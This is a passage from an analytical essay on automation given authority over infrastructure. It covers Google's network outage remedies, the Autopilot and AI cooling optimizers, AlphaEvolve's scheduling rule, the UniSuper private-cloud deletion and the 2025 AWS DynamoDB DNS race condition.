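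A safeguard in Google's VPN service prolonged the recovery. The service's control plane had entered a protective state, which blocked changes that might damage working connections. In three regions, engineers had to move it out of that state by hand, and the service returned there at 16:30, 20 minutes after the general recovery. Until June 4, a service for managing programming interfaces failed in half of its attempts to distribute new configurations, so existing customers' interfaces kept working on their old settings while new ones returned errors.

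Liu and colleagues described emergency tools for such cases, which work without the services that a large outage might disable. Engineers seldom need these tools, so bugs in them can go unnoticed until an emergency. Google regularly tests them on a small scale and, where it can, builds them from the same code as its everyday tools.

Automation can also directly remove the tools for diagnosing an outage. In another Google outage that Liu and colleagues analyzed, a program mistakenly took many working switches out of service. Each switch connected a rack of servers, where Google ran test programs to detect lost traffic. The monitoring system removed the test programs along with the switches, so it reported no loss.

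### Refusing a request "regardless of origin"

Google kept the maintenance software off until it had safeguards against stopping jobs in several locations at once. It also promised to make the cluster software reject such requests "regardless of origin". This is the most important remedy because it puts the limit in the program that carries out the requests. That protects the network from bugs in other programs and from engineers who type the wrong command, which fixing the original bug would not have done. At Reddit, the equivalent would have been for AWS to refuse to terminate a third of the servers at once, whatever the autoscaler requested.

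Someone must be able to lift such a limit, as with Nygard's governor, and that override is another power to keep track of.

The other remedies dealt with the long recovery. Google said it would store the network configuration at each location so that it survived a complete shutdown, and expected this to make recovery about ten times faster. It would also extend how long the network could fail static and test its emergency tools against such failures. Nolan later gave a reason to check that these tests take place. In a talk, she called testing fail-static behavior "scary, and easy to neglect", since a realistic test means switching off the control of a network people are using.

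By 2024 Google had extended the principle to most changes in its data center networks. Programs that plan changes now send requests to a separate layer of software instead of making the changes directly. This layer limits how many changes can proceed at once, checks the health of the network and requires most equipment to be free of traffic before it is altered. In one case reported by Liu and colleagues, a bug corrupted the planning model for every Google data center network, and other automation responded by requesting a huge number of changes. The layer let only a few through and alerted people to the unusual backlog.

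Google also closed the gap in BGP with simple backup routes that stay in place when the normal ones disappear. In a later incident, a software fault made a data center network withdraw a route it needed, and the backup routes kept the traffic flowing. Liu and colleagues judged that proper separation would have confined the 2019 outage to a single cluster and that the backup routes would have reduced the damage further. They were assessing their own system with hindsight, but the later incident is direct evidence that the backup routes work.

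A program that requests two changes at once through the new layer may end up waiting for itself, blocking every program behind it until a person intervenes. The layer covers only requests that pass through software. During one expansion, workers unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic, and Google could respond only by giving them better warnings and live feedback.

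## Google's resource and cooling optimizers: delegation that worked

Companies write postmortems when automation fails, so the outages at Reddit and Google cannot show how delegation usually turns out. Google has also published accounts of optimizers that took over decisions from its staff and made them better than the staff had. Autopilot decides how much memory and processor capacity jobs may use, and another optimizer controls the cooling in several data centers. Google also let an AI system, AlphaEvolve, write one of the rules for assigning jobs to machines.

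### How Autopilot sets a limit

Google runs its jobs on Borg, a cluster manager similar to Kubernetes. A job consists of tasks, usually identical copies of one program, and each task has a limit on the memory and processor capacity it may use. Because Borg may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, job owners who set limits by hand tended to set them too high. Google charged them for what they reserved, but this had little effect because a crash was worse for them than paying for spare memory.

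Autopilot works out a job's limits from that job's own history. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe two methods. For memory, the simpler one works like this:

1. Record each task's highest memory use in every five-minute period.
2. Give older readings less weight. A reading loses half its weight every 48 hours, so one from four days ago counts a quarter as much as a new one.
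3. Choose a value near the top of the weighted readings, by default the 98th percentile for most large jobs. Small jobs suffer more from losing a task, so for them Autopilot skips the weighting and takes the highest recent peak.
4. Add a safety margin of 10 to 15%, or less if the limit is large.
5. Apply the highest result from the past hour, which keeps the limit from fluctuating.

A small job whose tasks recently peaked at 8 gigabytes would get a limit of about 9.

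The second method uses machine learning to fit some of these settings to each job, such as how quickly old readings fade and how large the margin is. It runs many simple models side by side. Each model tries every possible limit and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = a × readings above the limit + b × readings below the limit + c if the limit changes

Autopilot penalizes a limit for usage readings above it, which represent delayed or failed requests, and for readings below it, which represent wasted machines. It also penalizes frequent changes to the limit, which can force tasks to move. Google's engineers tuned the weights of these penalties, so people still decided how much waste to accept to avoid a crash. For each job, Autopilot then uses the model with the lowest past penalty. It can also score limits it never applied by checking them against recorded usage, so it seldom has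 to crash a task to learn that a limit is too low.

### Autopilot compared with manual limits

Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting the limit. Borg immediately kills a task that exceeds a hard limit, but kills one that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts the days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

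| How the limit was set | Average share of memory unused | Days without a memory failure | Days with serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

Autopilot wasted less memory and had fewer serious failures. The machine learning method killed individual tasks more often than the simpler method, 0.013 times per task per day compared with 0.002. Its designers accepted this for jobs that could tolerate losing tasks. Google publishes a maximum rate at which job owners should expect Borg to stop tasks. When the actual rate is lower, Autopilot can try tighter limits.

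This was not a controlled experiment, because Google needed the owners' consent to move large production jobs, and some jobs may have stayed on manual limits because Autopilot handled them badly. The team therefore also followed 500 jobs through the switch to Autopilot. Their average unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, which freed the equivalent of about 1,700 machines. Summed across the jobs, days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 in the month after. Almost all these jobs also changed from hard to soft limits, which might have helped reduce failures, but jobs with manual soft limits had many serious failures. The sample left out jobs whose migration had failed, which Rzadca and colleagues considered too rare to matter, though they gave no number.

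### How job owners came to use it

By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's fleet. Job owners at first had to opt in. For jobs still on manual limits, Autopilot ran in simulation, and Google's standard monitoring dashboard showed the limits it would have set. Owners could see how it would have handled a busy day or a new software version before letting it set the limits.

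Once Google trusted the results, it turned Autopilot on for all new jobs and for existing jobs that used up to about ten machines' worth of resources. It told users well in advance and let them opt out. Rzadca and colleagues report "practically no user backlash", though this could mean that users approved or that they paid little attention.

Owners could set upper and lower bounds, choose between the methods, or state how well a job tolerated crashes. They could also replace Autopilot's calculation with their own program, and Autopilot would then only apply the result. Three months after Google introduced this option, these custom programs managed 13% of the fleet's resources.

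Google tested changes to Autopilot in a similar way. A new method ran first on old data and then beside the live system, which logged its recommendations without applying them. Next, it controlled limits for a small share of users in one cluster. Google then extended it to the fleet one cluster at a time, waiting several hours between clusters.

Autopilot can also change the number of tasks in a job, and it is slow to remove them. For about three quarters of the jobs, it waits two or three days after load falls, while the Kubernetes autoscaler waits only five minutes by default. Owners can also have Autopilot remove tasks gradually, normally halving the number over an hour. This gradual removal is similar to the governor that Nygard recommended after the Reddit outage.

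### Cooling: from recommending to acting

Google's data center operators first received cooling advice from a machine learning system built with DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same parent company. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some predicted the building's energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended setting would stay within operating limits. In a test at a working data center, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the energy the building used beyond what its computers needed by 15%.

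Operators still had to vet and apply each recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the advice, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment could help. But applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and operators asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. The same desire to stop checking software also affects approval settings for AI agents.

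The new system acts on its own. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts the effects of different settings and discards those whose predicted effects are too uncertain. It checks the best remaining settings against safety limits defined by the operators, then sends them to the data center. A local control system there checks them against its own limits before applying them. Google's cluster software had no such safeguard in the June 2019 outage. Operators now approve the range of settings the software can choose from, rather than each individual setting.

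Operators can turn off AI control at any time. The system also turns it off automatically if it breaks a safety limit, changing over gradually to avoid jolting the equipment. In both cases, the site's older automatic rules take over. This makes it easier for operators to turn off AI control, because nobody has to run the plant by hand afterwards, but the site has to keep those rules in working order even if it seldom uses them.

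Cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than before AI control, and about 30% better after nine months. Google had deliberately given up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow range, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Widening it would give the software more authority without any visible change in the control room. Gamble and Gao do not explain who would decide to widen it or how operators would find out.

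According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), operators noticed the system choosing settings that seemed counterintuitive during a tornado watch in the American Midwest, but on closer inspection the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. The anecdote is second-hand, but it suggests that operators at that site were still watching the system and could work out what it was doing.

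### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to improve how Borg chooses a machine for a job. A poor choice can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no processor capacity to go with it, so that no further job fits. AlphaEvolve found this scoring rule:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

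Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favors machines with higher scores, though it also weighs other objectives. A machine where a job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −5.25. The first machine scores higher because the job would leave its remaining resources better balanced.

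Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported an average gain of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources from the rule, which had by then been in use for more than a year. Google DeepMind also stressed that engineers could read and debug the rule and predict its behavior, as the arithmetic above illustrates. The formula doesn't show why these four terms suit Google's workloads better than the previous rule did. For that, engineers relied on simulations with past workloads and measurements after the release.

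AlphaEvolve had no control over Borg. It proposed a rule, people deployed it, and the rule stayed the same until somebody changed it. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not place a job on a machine that can't run it.

*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes another Google system of this kind, a model that predicts how long virtual servers will keep running. Borg has used it since early 2024 to free up whole machines. Google built the model into Borg's program because separate model servers would themselves have run on Borg, so a fault in them could have spread to the scheduler they depended on. Engineers test and release the model like any other change to Borg, although a learned model is harder to read than AlphaEvolve's formula.

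Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes the system as becoming "a core component of our infrastructure". AlphaEvolve had improved rules for storing data in caches and in Google's Spanner database. In July Google made it available to all its cloud customers, and Beyer (2026) noted that it gives them human-readable code. Customers still have to decide whether to read that code before they use it. *HardwareDx* (2026), published in November, covers a Google model that diagnoses faulty parts in broken machines. If the model's service fails, hand-written rules take over, and a technician handles cases that have gone through too many attempts.

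### Why the authority stayed visible

The five questions mostly have better answers for these optimizers than for the outages. Cooling operators asked for automatic control, and owners of large jobs chose Autopilot. Owners of small jobs got Autopilot by default, after a warning, and Google applied the scheduling rule to the whole fleet. Staff could follow Autopilot on a dashboard and read the scheduling rule as code. They could take back control by opting out of Autopilot, exiting AI control of the cooling, or replacing the scheduling rule.

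Autopilot can cause Borg to evict tasks whose owners never enabled it. When Autopilot raises a task's limit, the task can become too large for its current machine. Borg may then evict other owners' lower-priority tasks, which can in turn displace more tasks. Google had reduced the number of priority levels to shorten these chains. An owner's bounds, a team's quota and the size of a machine all restrict how far Autopilot can raise a limit.

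Even when owners knew Autopilot was active, they sometimes misunderstood a failure. One group blamed Autopilot for repeated crashes. After a few weeks, the group found that tighter limits had exposed a rare bug in its own program, which wrote to the wrong part of memory.

Google made these systems' authority visible in several ways, but their mistakes were also easy to catch and correct. Borg's jobs are built to survive the loss of a task, and the cooling system chooses new settings every five minutes. Engineers could measure success in unused memory, energy or recovered capacity, and could test many decisions on past data first. Deleting a customer's only copy of some data has none of these advantages. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the success came from good oversight and how much came from mistakes being easy to correct.

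### Whether owners can still set limits themselves

Google has not published a test of this. New jobs start under Autopilot, so an engineer who joined recently may never have set a memory limit. Autopilot is especially common among batch jobs, which run without a user waiting for each answer. It is on for 88% of them, measured by processor use, and Rzadca and colleagues suspect that owners like not having to specify limits at all.

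Many owners had little practice at setting limits even before Autopilot. In the sample of 10,000 jobs with manual limits, owners made only 334 changes in a month. In one case a program was leaking memory, and about two hours passed after the first alert before the on-call engineer managed to raise the limit. The teams behind some large services had adjusted their limits eight or twelve times a month, so they had more skill to lose. Loss of skill is also a problem with automation more generally.

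Autopilot would probably have kept the leaking program running by raising its limit. Rzadca and colleagues count this as an advantage because it would have given engineers more time to find the leak. But the engineers might also have started looking later without the crashes that triggered the alert.

### What the builders left out

The people who built these systems, or their employer, wrote nearly all the accounts of them. Rzadca and colleagues are the most open about possible bias. They mention that unusually bad results helped them find bugs, but they describe no outage that Autopilot caused. New jobs wait in a queue until Autopilot recommends a limit, and the paper does not explain what happens to them if Autopilot is down.

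Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators left AI control of cooling or how often the automatic exit was needed, and they say only that "multiple" data centers used the system. Google DeepMind has not reported how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals engineers rejected or later withdrew. Companies also have little reason to publish papers about optimizers they abandoned, so these cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate, just as postmortems cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

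## UniSuper, 2024: a deletion date nobody knew had been set

Early in 2023, Google staff were setting up servers for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one field blank in an internal tool. The tool set a one-year term by default. In May 2024, after the term had ended, Google's software deleted the servers and everything on them. UniSuper's members could not log in to their accounts for about a week.

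UniSuper manages retirement savings, mainly for people who work in universities and research. It reported more than 647,000 members and over 135 billion Australian dollars in investments (UniSuper, 2024). It moved much of its computing to Google during 2023, including 1,900 virtual machines that did not run live services, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UniSuper private cloud outage caused by Google Cloud issues*.

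### From a blank field to a deletion

UniSuper used Google Cloud VMware Engine, which provides private clouds. Each private cloud is a group of physical servers that run VMware's software and are reserved for one customer. UniSuper needed capacity in particular places, so Google's operators used an internal capacity management tool to create one of UniSuper's private clouds.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that the operators followed the company's control procedures but left one parameter blank. The tool then assigned a fixed term of one year with automatic deletion at the end, a default that Google calls "then unknown". Google retired the tool and automated the task in the last quarter of 2023, but the term already recorded for UniSuper did not change, and the deletion went ahead.

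Google Cloud does not say who was unaware of the default. Somebody must have programmed it, possibly for a sensible reason such as reclaiming hardware after a trial. Google Cloud's *VMware Engine release notes* did announce, in November 2021, a 60-day limit on private clouds with a single server, which were meant for testing. The public programming interface calls this type TIME_LIMITED, and Google Cloud warns there that it "will be deleted after defined period of time". A customer who doesn't choose a type there gets a standard private cloud, whereas leaving the setting blank in the internal tool led to a one-year term. Google has not said whether that term was connected to the 60-day limit.

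### Why UniSuper received no warning

Google's system notified customers before a deletion that they had requested. UniSuper had requested nothing, so it received no notice.

Google sent deletion notices only when a customer had requested the deletion. Those notices are useful because a colleague may have clicked the wrong button or an intruder may have taken over the account. But customers who haven't requested a deletion need the warning more, since those who have usually know about it. If Google had sent a notice for every deletion, UniSuper would have received one however the date had been set. Google had applied this principle after its 2019 network outage, when it promised that its cluster software would reject dangerous requests "regardless of origin".

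Google and UniSuper had a year to act before the deletion, compared with the 16 seconds Reddit's engineers had to react. One email about the date would probably have been enough warning.

### What Google deleted and what survived

The companies explained the outage in stages, which led to lasting confusion about its size. UniSuper first told members about a disruption on May 2. On May 7, in a statement reproduced in UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), Google blamed a misconfiguration that had triggered "a previously unknown software bug". A day later the two chief executives said that Google had deleted UniSuper's "Private Cloud subscription". They added that UniSuper had kept duplicates in "two geographies" and that the deletion had reached both.

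This sounded as if UniSuper had lost everything it had at Google. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* referred to "cloud accounts being deleted". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* concluded that UniSuper could restore its services only because it had a backup with another provider. Even after Google published its report, TechSpot opened its article by saying the mistake had erased UniSuper's account and backups, although it mentioned further down that Google had said otherwise.

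According to Google Cloud, the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds. The others survived, as did UniSuper's Google account, its projects, and the backups it kept in the same region in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service. Google had an interest in making the damage look small, but UniSuper added a note to its own statement referring readers to Google's report for clarification, which suggests that it accepts this version.

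The "two geographies" were probably two zones, which are separate groups of data center facilities within one region. Google Cloud says the deleted private cloud spanned two zones, and its *About VMware Engine private clouds* says all the servers in a private cloud are in the same region. The second zone protected UniSuper against a fire or a power failure in the first. But one private cloud covered both zones, so a single deletion removed the servers in both.

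Google Cloud credits the recovery to backups in its own storage service and another company's backup software, while UniSuper credited backups with an additional provider. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) summarizes an outside audit that called the company's backups across several clouds crucial. Both sets of backups may have helped, but neither company has said how much each contributed. The claim that only the outside backup saved UniSuper doesn't fit Google's account. Still, UniSuper had good reason to pay for a copy elsewhere, because it could not have known in advance which of its data at Google would survive a faulty deletion.

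Staff from both companies rebuilt hundreds of virtual machines, along with databases and applications. Members could log in again from midday on May 9, though their balances at first left out unprocessed transactions. The mobile app was back by May 13 and the last online services by May 15. Pensions went out as usual, and UniSuper's investment staff kept working throughout. UniSuper gave members an extra week to change their insurance and backdated the investment switches they had requested in writing during the outage. It said in May 2024 that its backups had "minimised data loss", and in 2025 that it had lost no member data.

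### Authority that nobody had decided to grant

Reddit and Google knew that the software behind their outages could stop servers or jobs. In UniSuper's case, the people responsible did not know that any program had the authority to delete the private cloud, which makes it the clearest example of unnoticed delegation among these incidents.

Nobody had decided to grant the automation authority to delete UniSuper's entire private cloud. The operators had not chosen a term, and whoever wrote the default was setting a general rule rather than deciding anything about UniSuper. Nobody appears to have known about the deletion date until the outage, so neither UniSuper nor Google could have revoked the authority beforehand. Google later searched its database and reviewed every private cloud by hand for similar risks, but it has not said whether it found any.

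The delay also kept the usual safeguards from catching the mistake. A trial at one site or a staged rollout can reveal damage that appears soon after a change, but UniSuper's private cloud worked normally until the deletion date, so it would have correctly passed a health check every day. By the time of the deletion, the tool had been out of use for months, and its former operators had no reason to think about it. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's own handbook on running large systems, had already described how important automation that runs only rarely is hard to test and often especially fragile, because its faults take so long to show.

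The same chapter describes an earlier deletion with a similar delay. Google had sped up a very large database by configuring it not to use the first disk in each machine. A year later, another program treated the unused first disks as a sign that the machines had no storage set up, and wiped all the machines. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere. The engineers concluded that they should be careful about letting automation rely on "implicit 'safety' signals". In both cases, software deleted data because something was absent, though the database's owners had chosen to leave the disk unused, while the blank field at UniSuper was an oversight.

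A limit on the speed of deletions, such as Nygard's governor, would not have helped UniSuper, which lost one private cloud in one deletion that any reasonable limit would have allowed. A cap on erasures per hour would have limited the damage in an incident at Google. An engineer tried to erase a single rack of machines in the company's content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular material close to users, but a faulty query sent every machine in the network to be erased. The cleanup took two days. The incident informed the advice in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018), which describes a checking service that Google has run since 2009. Before a program does something risky to a machine, it requests permission from the service and receives a yes or no with a reason.

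Perot and Schulman also list rules that depend on the state of the machine, such as letting a program reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it. A similar rule for deletions would have flagged the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud, which was running hundreds of them. Customers sometimes want to delete a private cloud while its machines are still running, so the software would have to ask the customer instead of always blocking the deletion, and UniSuper would have refused. Google Cloud does not say whether deletions in VMware Engine went through any such check.

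### Whether full automation removes the error

Google Cloud's first remedy was to retire the internal tool and automate its task. Google Cloud says it did this in late 2023, months before the deletion of UniSuper's data, so this step could not have prevented it, though it might still protect other customers.

Automation prevents this mistake because operators no longer fill in the form. Google's engineers argue that, in general, people who repeat a procedure hundreds of times won't do it the same way each time, while a bug fixed in code is fixed for every later use. Customers now control the setup, and iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* noted that they would receive a warning if their private cloud were due for deletion. Google also says it corrected the behavior that scheduled private clouds like UniSuper's for deletion. That correction matters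 more than retiring the tool, because it should make a blank parameter harmless whether a person or software leaves it blank.

The argument against full automation is that an automated process also needs a value for every setting. When nobody supplies one, it uses a default that a programmer chose earlier, and no operator is there to question the blank field. The bad default in the old tool harmed only UniSuper, but one in a fully automated system that every customer uses could affect many more.

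Google Cloud had an outage on June 12, 2025, which it attributed to "an invalid automated quota update", a change to the limits on how much customers may use its services. The update contained "unintended blank fields", according to a passage from Google's incident report reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Google's databases copied the update around the world within seconds. The program that checked the limits could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had released the program's new code one region at a time, but the faulty part had never run, because only a policy change of this kind would trigger it. The main disruption lasted three hours.

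The outage differed from UniSuper's because those blanks gave no program the power to delete anything, but it shows that blank fields can get into an automated process too. It was also much easier to detect, because the program crashed on the missing values at once, whereas the tool used for UniSuper had silently filled one in.

Google has since made email notices depend on a setting that customers can overlook. In March 2025, VMware Engine began using Essential Contacts, a list of addresses that each customer sets up, to send emails about events that affect service. Since April 15, 2026, it has emailed notices only to that list. Google Cloud's *Latest service announcements* tells customers that they must set up the list to avoid missing important notices. A customer who hasn't could miss a warning without knowing that Google had tried to give one.

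Defaults can also protect people. When a customer deletes a private cloud with Google's command-line tool without specifying a delay, the tool waits three hours, according to Google Cloud's *Delete a private cloud*. Since February 2025, customers have also had seven days to restore a deleted private cloud. Google cuts the connections immediately but keeps the data, so the owner of a busy service would notice while recovery was still simple. If an automatic deletion had worked this way in 2024, UniSuper's outage would probably have been much shorter. Google's report that May listed "soft delete", its name for recoverable deletion, among the safeguards that Google Cloud services already had. According to the release notes, private clouds got it nine months later.

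UniSuper responded with a manual for managing technology vendors and a standard process for assessing the risks they pose. These could prompt it to ask a provider whether any of its systems has an expiry date. In 2023, however, Google's staff would probably have said in good faith that none did.

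## Amazon DynamoDB, 2025: automation that deleted a live address record

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, software at AWS removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, one of its databases, in the company's northern Virginia region, and then could not restore them. Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then other AWS services had broken down, and the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours in total. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) lists Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit among the services the outage disrupted, and cites a Reuters description of it as the biggest internet disruption since the one at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

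The damage spread because AWS builds its own services on DynamoDB. *What caused the large AWS outage?* (Orosz, 2025) describes the database as so dependable that engineers tend to use it unless they find a reason not to. The region had a similar outage four years earlier, which also began with DNS errors and which AWS traced to the autoscaling engine of one of its services (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### Why DynamoDB's addresses need automation

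A program connects to DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address of a machine. If DNS returns no address, the program cannot connect, even if the database is working.

DynamoDB's DNS name leads to a large and changing set of machines. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described them in a December 2025 talk at AWS's re:Invent conference, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, each with hundreds of servers of various types behind it. DNS picks a load balancer at random in proportion to its weight, so one with a weight of two receives about twice as many customers as one with a weight of one. Whenever AWS adds servers behind a load balancer, its weight has to change. A half-broken site may still pass its health checks, and something has to remove its addresses from DNS.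 DynamoDB also has several names in each region, for example for the newer internet address format and for customers who must meet a US government encryption standard.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a service like DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records. No team could keep that many up to date by hand.

### The Planner and the Enactors

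AWS divided the work between two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a text file that describes how DNS should direct traffic across the region. An Enactor reads the latest plan and makes the changes in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. If the Planner breaks down, this part of the system fails static, meaning that no new plan appears and the existing addresses stay in place.

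Each region has three Enactors in separate groups of data centers, so that a failure at one site leaves two running. All three do the same work from the same plans without communicating with one another. AWS expected to need them most during a disaster, so it made them depend on as few other services as possible.

To apply a plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the one customers are using, then changes a single pointer so that DynamoDB's name leads to the new set. If the plan is bad, engineers can move the pointer back. Old sets pile up, and Route 53 might eventually run out of room for them, so after applying a plan, an Enactor runs a clean-up that deletes sets much older than the one it just installed.

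An Enactor must also acquire a lock before changing the records for a name. If the lock is taken, it waits and tries again. Other AWS teams build such locks with DynamoDB, but the Enactors keep DynamoDB reachable and so could hardly depend on it. They use a text record in Route 53 instead. AWS believed that two Enactors could safely work at the same time, and added the lock only to make the system easier to understand. Howard said that the three Enactors should fail to get the lock about equally often, but that night one of them failed several times in a row.

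### How an old plan replaced a new one

A race condition is a fault that appears only when separate programs happen to act in a particular order. The one in DynamoDB's DNS system worked as follows (the plan numbers are invented).

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100. It checks once that this is newer than the plan in force, number 99, and starts working through DynamoDB's names.
2. A keeps failing to get a lock and falls behind. The Planner continues writing plans and reaches number 160.
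3. Enactor B picks up plan 160, applies it to every name and starts its clean-up, which will delete plans much older than 160.
4. At about the same time, A gets the lock for the region's main name. Relying on its check from the first step, it replaces plan 160 with plan 100.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. The main name now points to records that no longer exist, and DNS returns no addresses.

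A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, calls this a classic "time-of-check to time-of-update flaw". The lock did not prevent this, because it only kept two Enactors from writing at once and did not check whether the plan was still current. If A had compared the plan numbers again in the same operation that changed the pointer, it would have found plan 160 and stopped.

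B made a different mistake by treating a plan's age as proof that nobody was using it. Google's automation had similarly taken an unused first disk as a sign that a machine was empty. The AWS rule was reasonable as long as no Enactor fell far behind. AWS engineers had considered the possibility of an Enactor installing a slightly old plan and decided that the next update would correct it, but they had not imagined a plan this old.

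Demirbas reproduced the race in a small model, building on an earlier one by Younas (2025). The race could not happen when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. It appeared once Demirbas split the work into three steps, between which another Enactor could act. He explains that the split gives up safety for speed, because an Enactor that did everything in one step would delay the others while it waited for slow changes. Both men knew what they were looking for, as Younas acknowledged, so their models confirm AWS's explanation but don't show that anyone should have found the fault sooner.

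### Why no Enactor could repair the record

The race alone would have caused a short outage. The Planner was still writing plans, and the next Enactor to apply one should have restored the addresses. But whenever an Enactor changed the main pointer, it also saved the previous plan in a second record so that an operator could return to it quickly, and if either change failed, neither took effect. The previous plan no longer existed, and the Enactors' code could not handle saving a pointer to a missing plan, so every update failed. All three Enactors had the same code, so the spares failed in the same way.

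The programmer Casey Muratori objected that AWS had explained the wrong fault. In Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, he pointed out that the hour-long talk spent twelve seconds on why the Enactors stopped. In his reading, an Enactor only had to copy the old name into the rollback record and write the new one, and neither step required the old name to point to anything. He added that the outage would have been the same if someone had deleted the wrong record by hand. The race would then be one way of triggering a more basic bug. Howard partly supports this reading, since he said AWS would have recovered from the deletion very quickly if the Enactors had kept working.

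*AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a Surfing Complexity post by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand, and Hochstein considers them all good decisions. The DynamoDB outage is closer than the Reddit outage to what Nolan meant by unforeseeable interactions.

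AWS had deliberately given automation the authority to change these records, and its engineers knew the automation was running. They did not know that it could delete the addresses customers were using and then be unable to replace them. At UniSuper, by contrast, no one had noticed that the authority existed at all.

### Finding the fault and repairing DNS by hand

AWS's monitoring alerted engineers within four minutes. Gergely Orosz (2025) reconstructed the response in *How AWS deals with a major outage*, with help from Gavin McCullagh, a senior engineer who was on the call. More than 100 services were affected, and by coincidence a smaller network fault had started in one group of data centers at almost the same time. A program that sorts through measurements pointed to the network. This was plausible because databases depend on networks, so the responders concentrated on the network until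 12:26 AM, when a colleague's message made them realize that something larger was wrong.

Meanwhile, the DynamoDB team responsible for DNS had received hundreds of alarms. One identified the cause directly, but the team took 15 minutes to find it. Howard advised his audience to think about this before adding another alarm in response to an incident. By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the outage began, the engineers knew that DynamoDB's DNS records were at fault.

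The team then had to overwrite these records by hand, a job the automation had always done. Many of its repair tools worked through the Enactors, which were broken. AWS had practiced for updates stopping, but not for the Enactors being unusable. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which was harmless for software but slowed down tired people trying to tell the plans apart.

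The Register had blamed the slow recovery on a "brain drain" of experienced staff. Gergely Orosz's account contradicts this. Seven DynamoDB engineers with more than 50 years at Amazon between them joined the call, and some had built the Enactors. McCullagh works for AWS and has a reason to defend it, but colleagues could easily dispute a false claim about who was on the call. The engineers apparently understood the system well but lacked practice in working without it.

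As a first, temporary repair, at 1:15 AM engineers made the DNS servers in one of AWS's internal networks return DynamoDB's addresses regardless of what the official records contained. This restored several services that AWS itself relied on, including the one that checks users' permissions, along with some of the tools for the main repair.

For the public records, the engineers found that the old sets kept for rollback still existed. They stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and created a new one to one of those sets. Addresses were available again at 2:25 AM, but some customers had to wait until 2:40 because their systems were still using a stored empty answer. Because the engineers had stopped the automation first, no Enactor could interfere with the repair the way Puppet had interfered with the migration at Reddit.

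### A backlog that kept AWS from launching servers

Servers that customers had already rented kept running through the night. Customers had trouble launching new ones, and this problem lasted much longer than the DynamoDB failure.

AWS's server manager, called DropletWorkflow Manager, holds a lease on every physical machine in the region. To keep each lease, it has to check the machine's state every few minutes, and the check requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. AWS starts new virtual servers only on machines with a valid lease, so customers got insufficient-capacity errors even though the machines were available.

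When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases on a huge number of machines, and the attempts took so long that they timed out. This can go on indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager can complete 1,000 leases a minute, an attempt expires after ten minutes, and 30,000 machines are waiting. If it works on all of them at once, each attempt is only a third finished when it expires and has to start again, so the manager works at full capacity without completing any.

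Engineers call this congestive collapse. AWS had held a conference session on it in 2023, where the examples included an incident during Amazon's 2018 Prime Day sale and the remedies included limits on incoming traffic. But AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this particular program. Its engineers worked carefully to avoid making things worse, and several attempts at recovery failed. At 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the manager, which emptied its queues. In the invented example, a limit of 5,000 machines at a time would let each batch finish in five minutes. By 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

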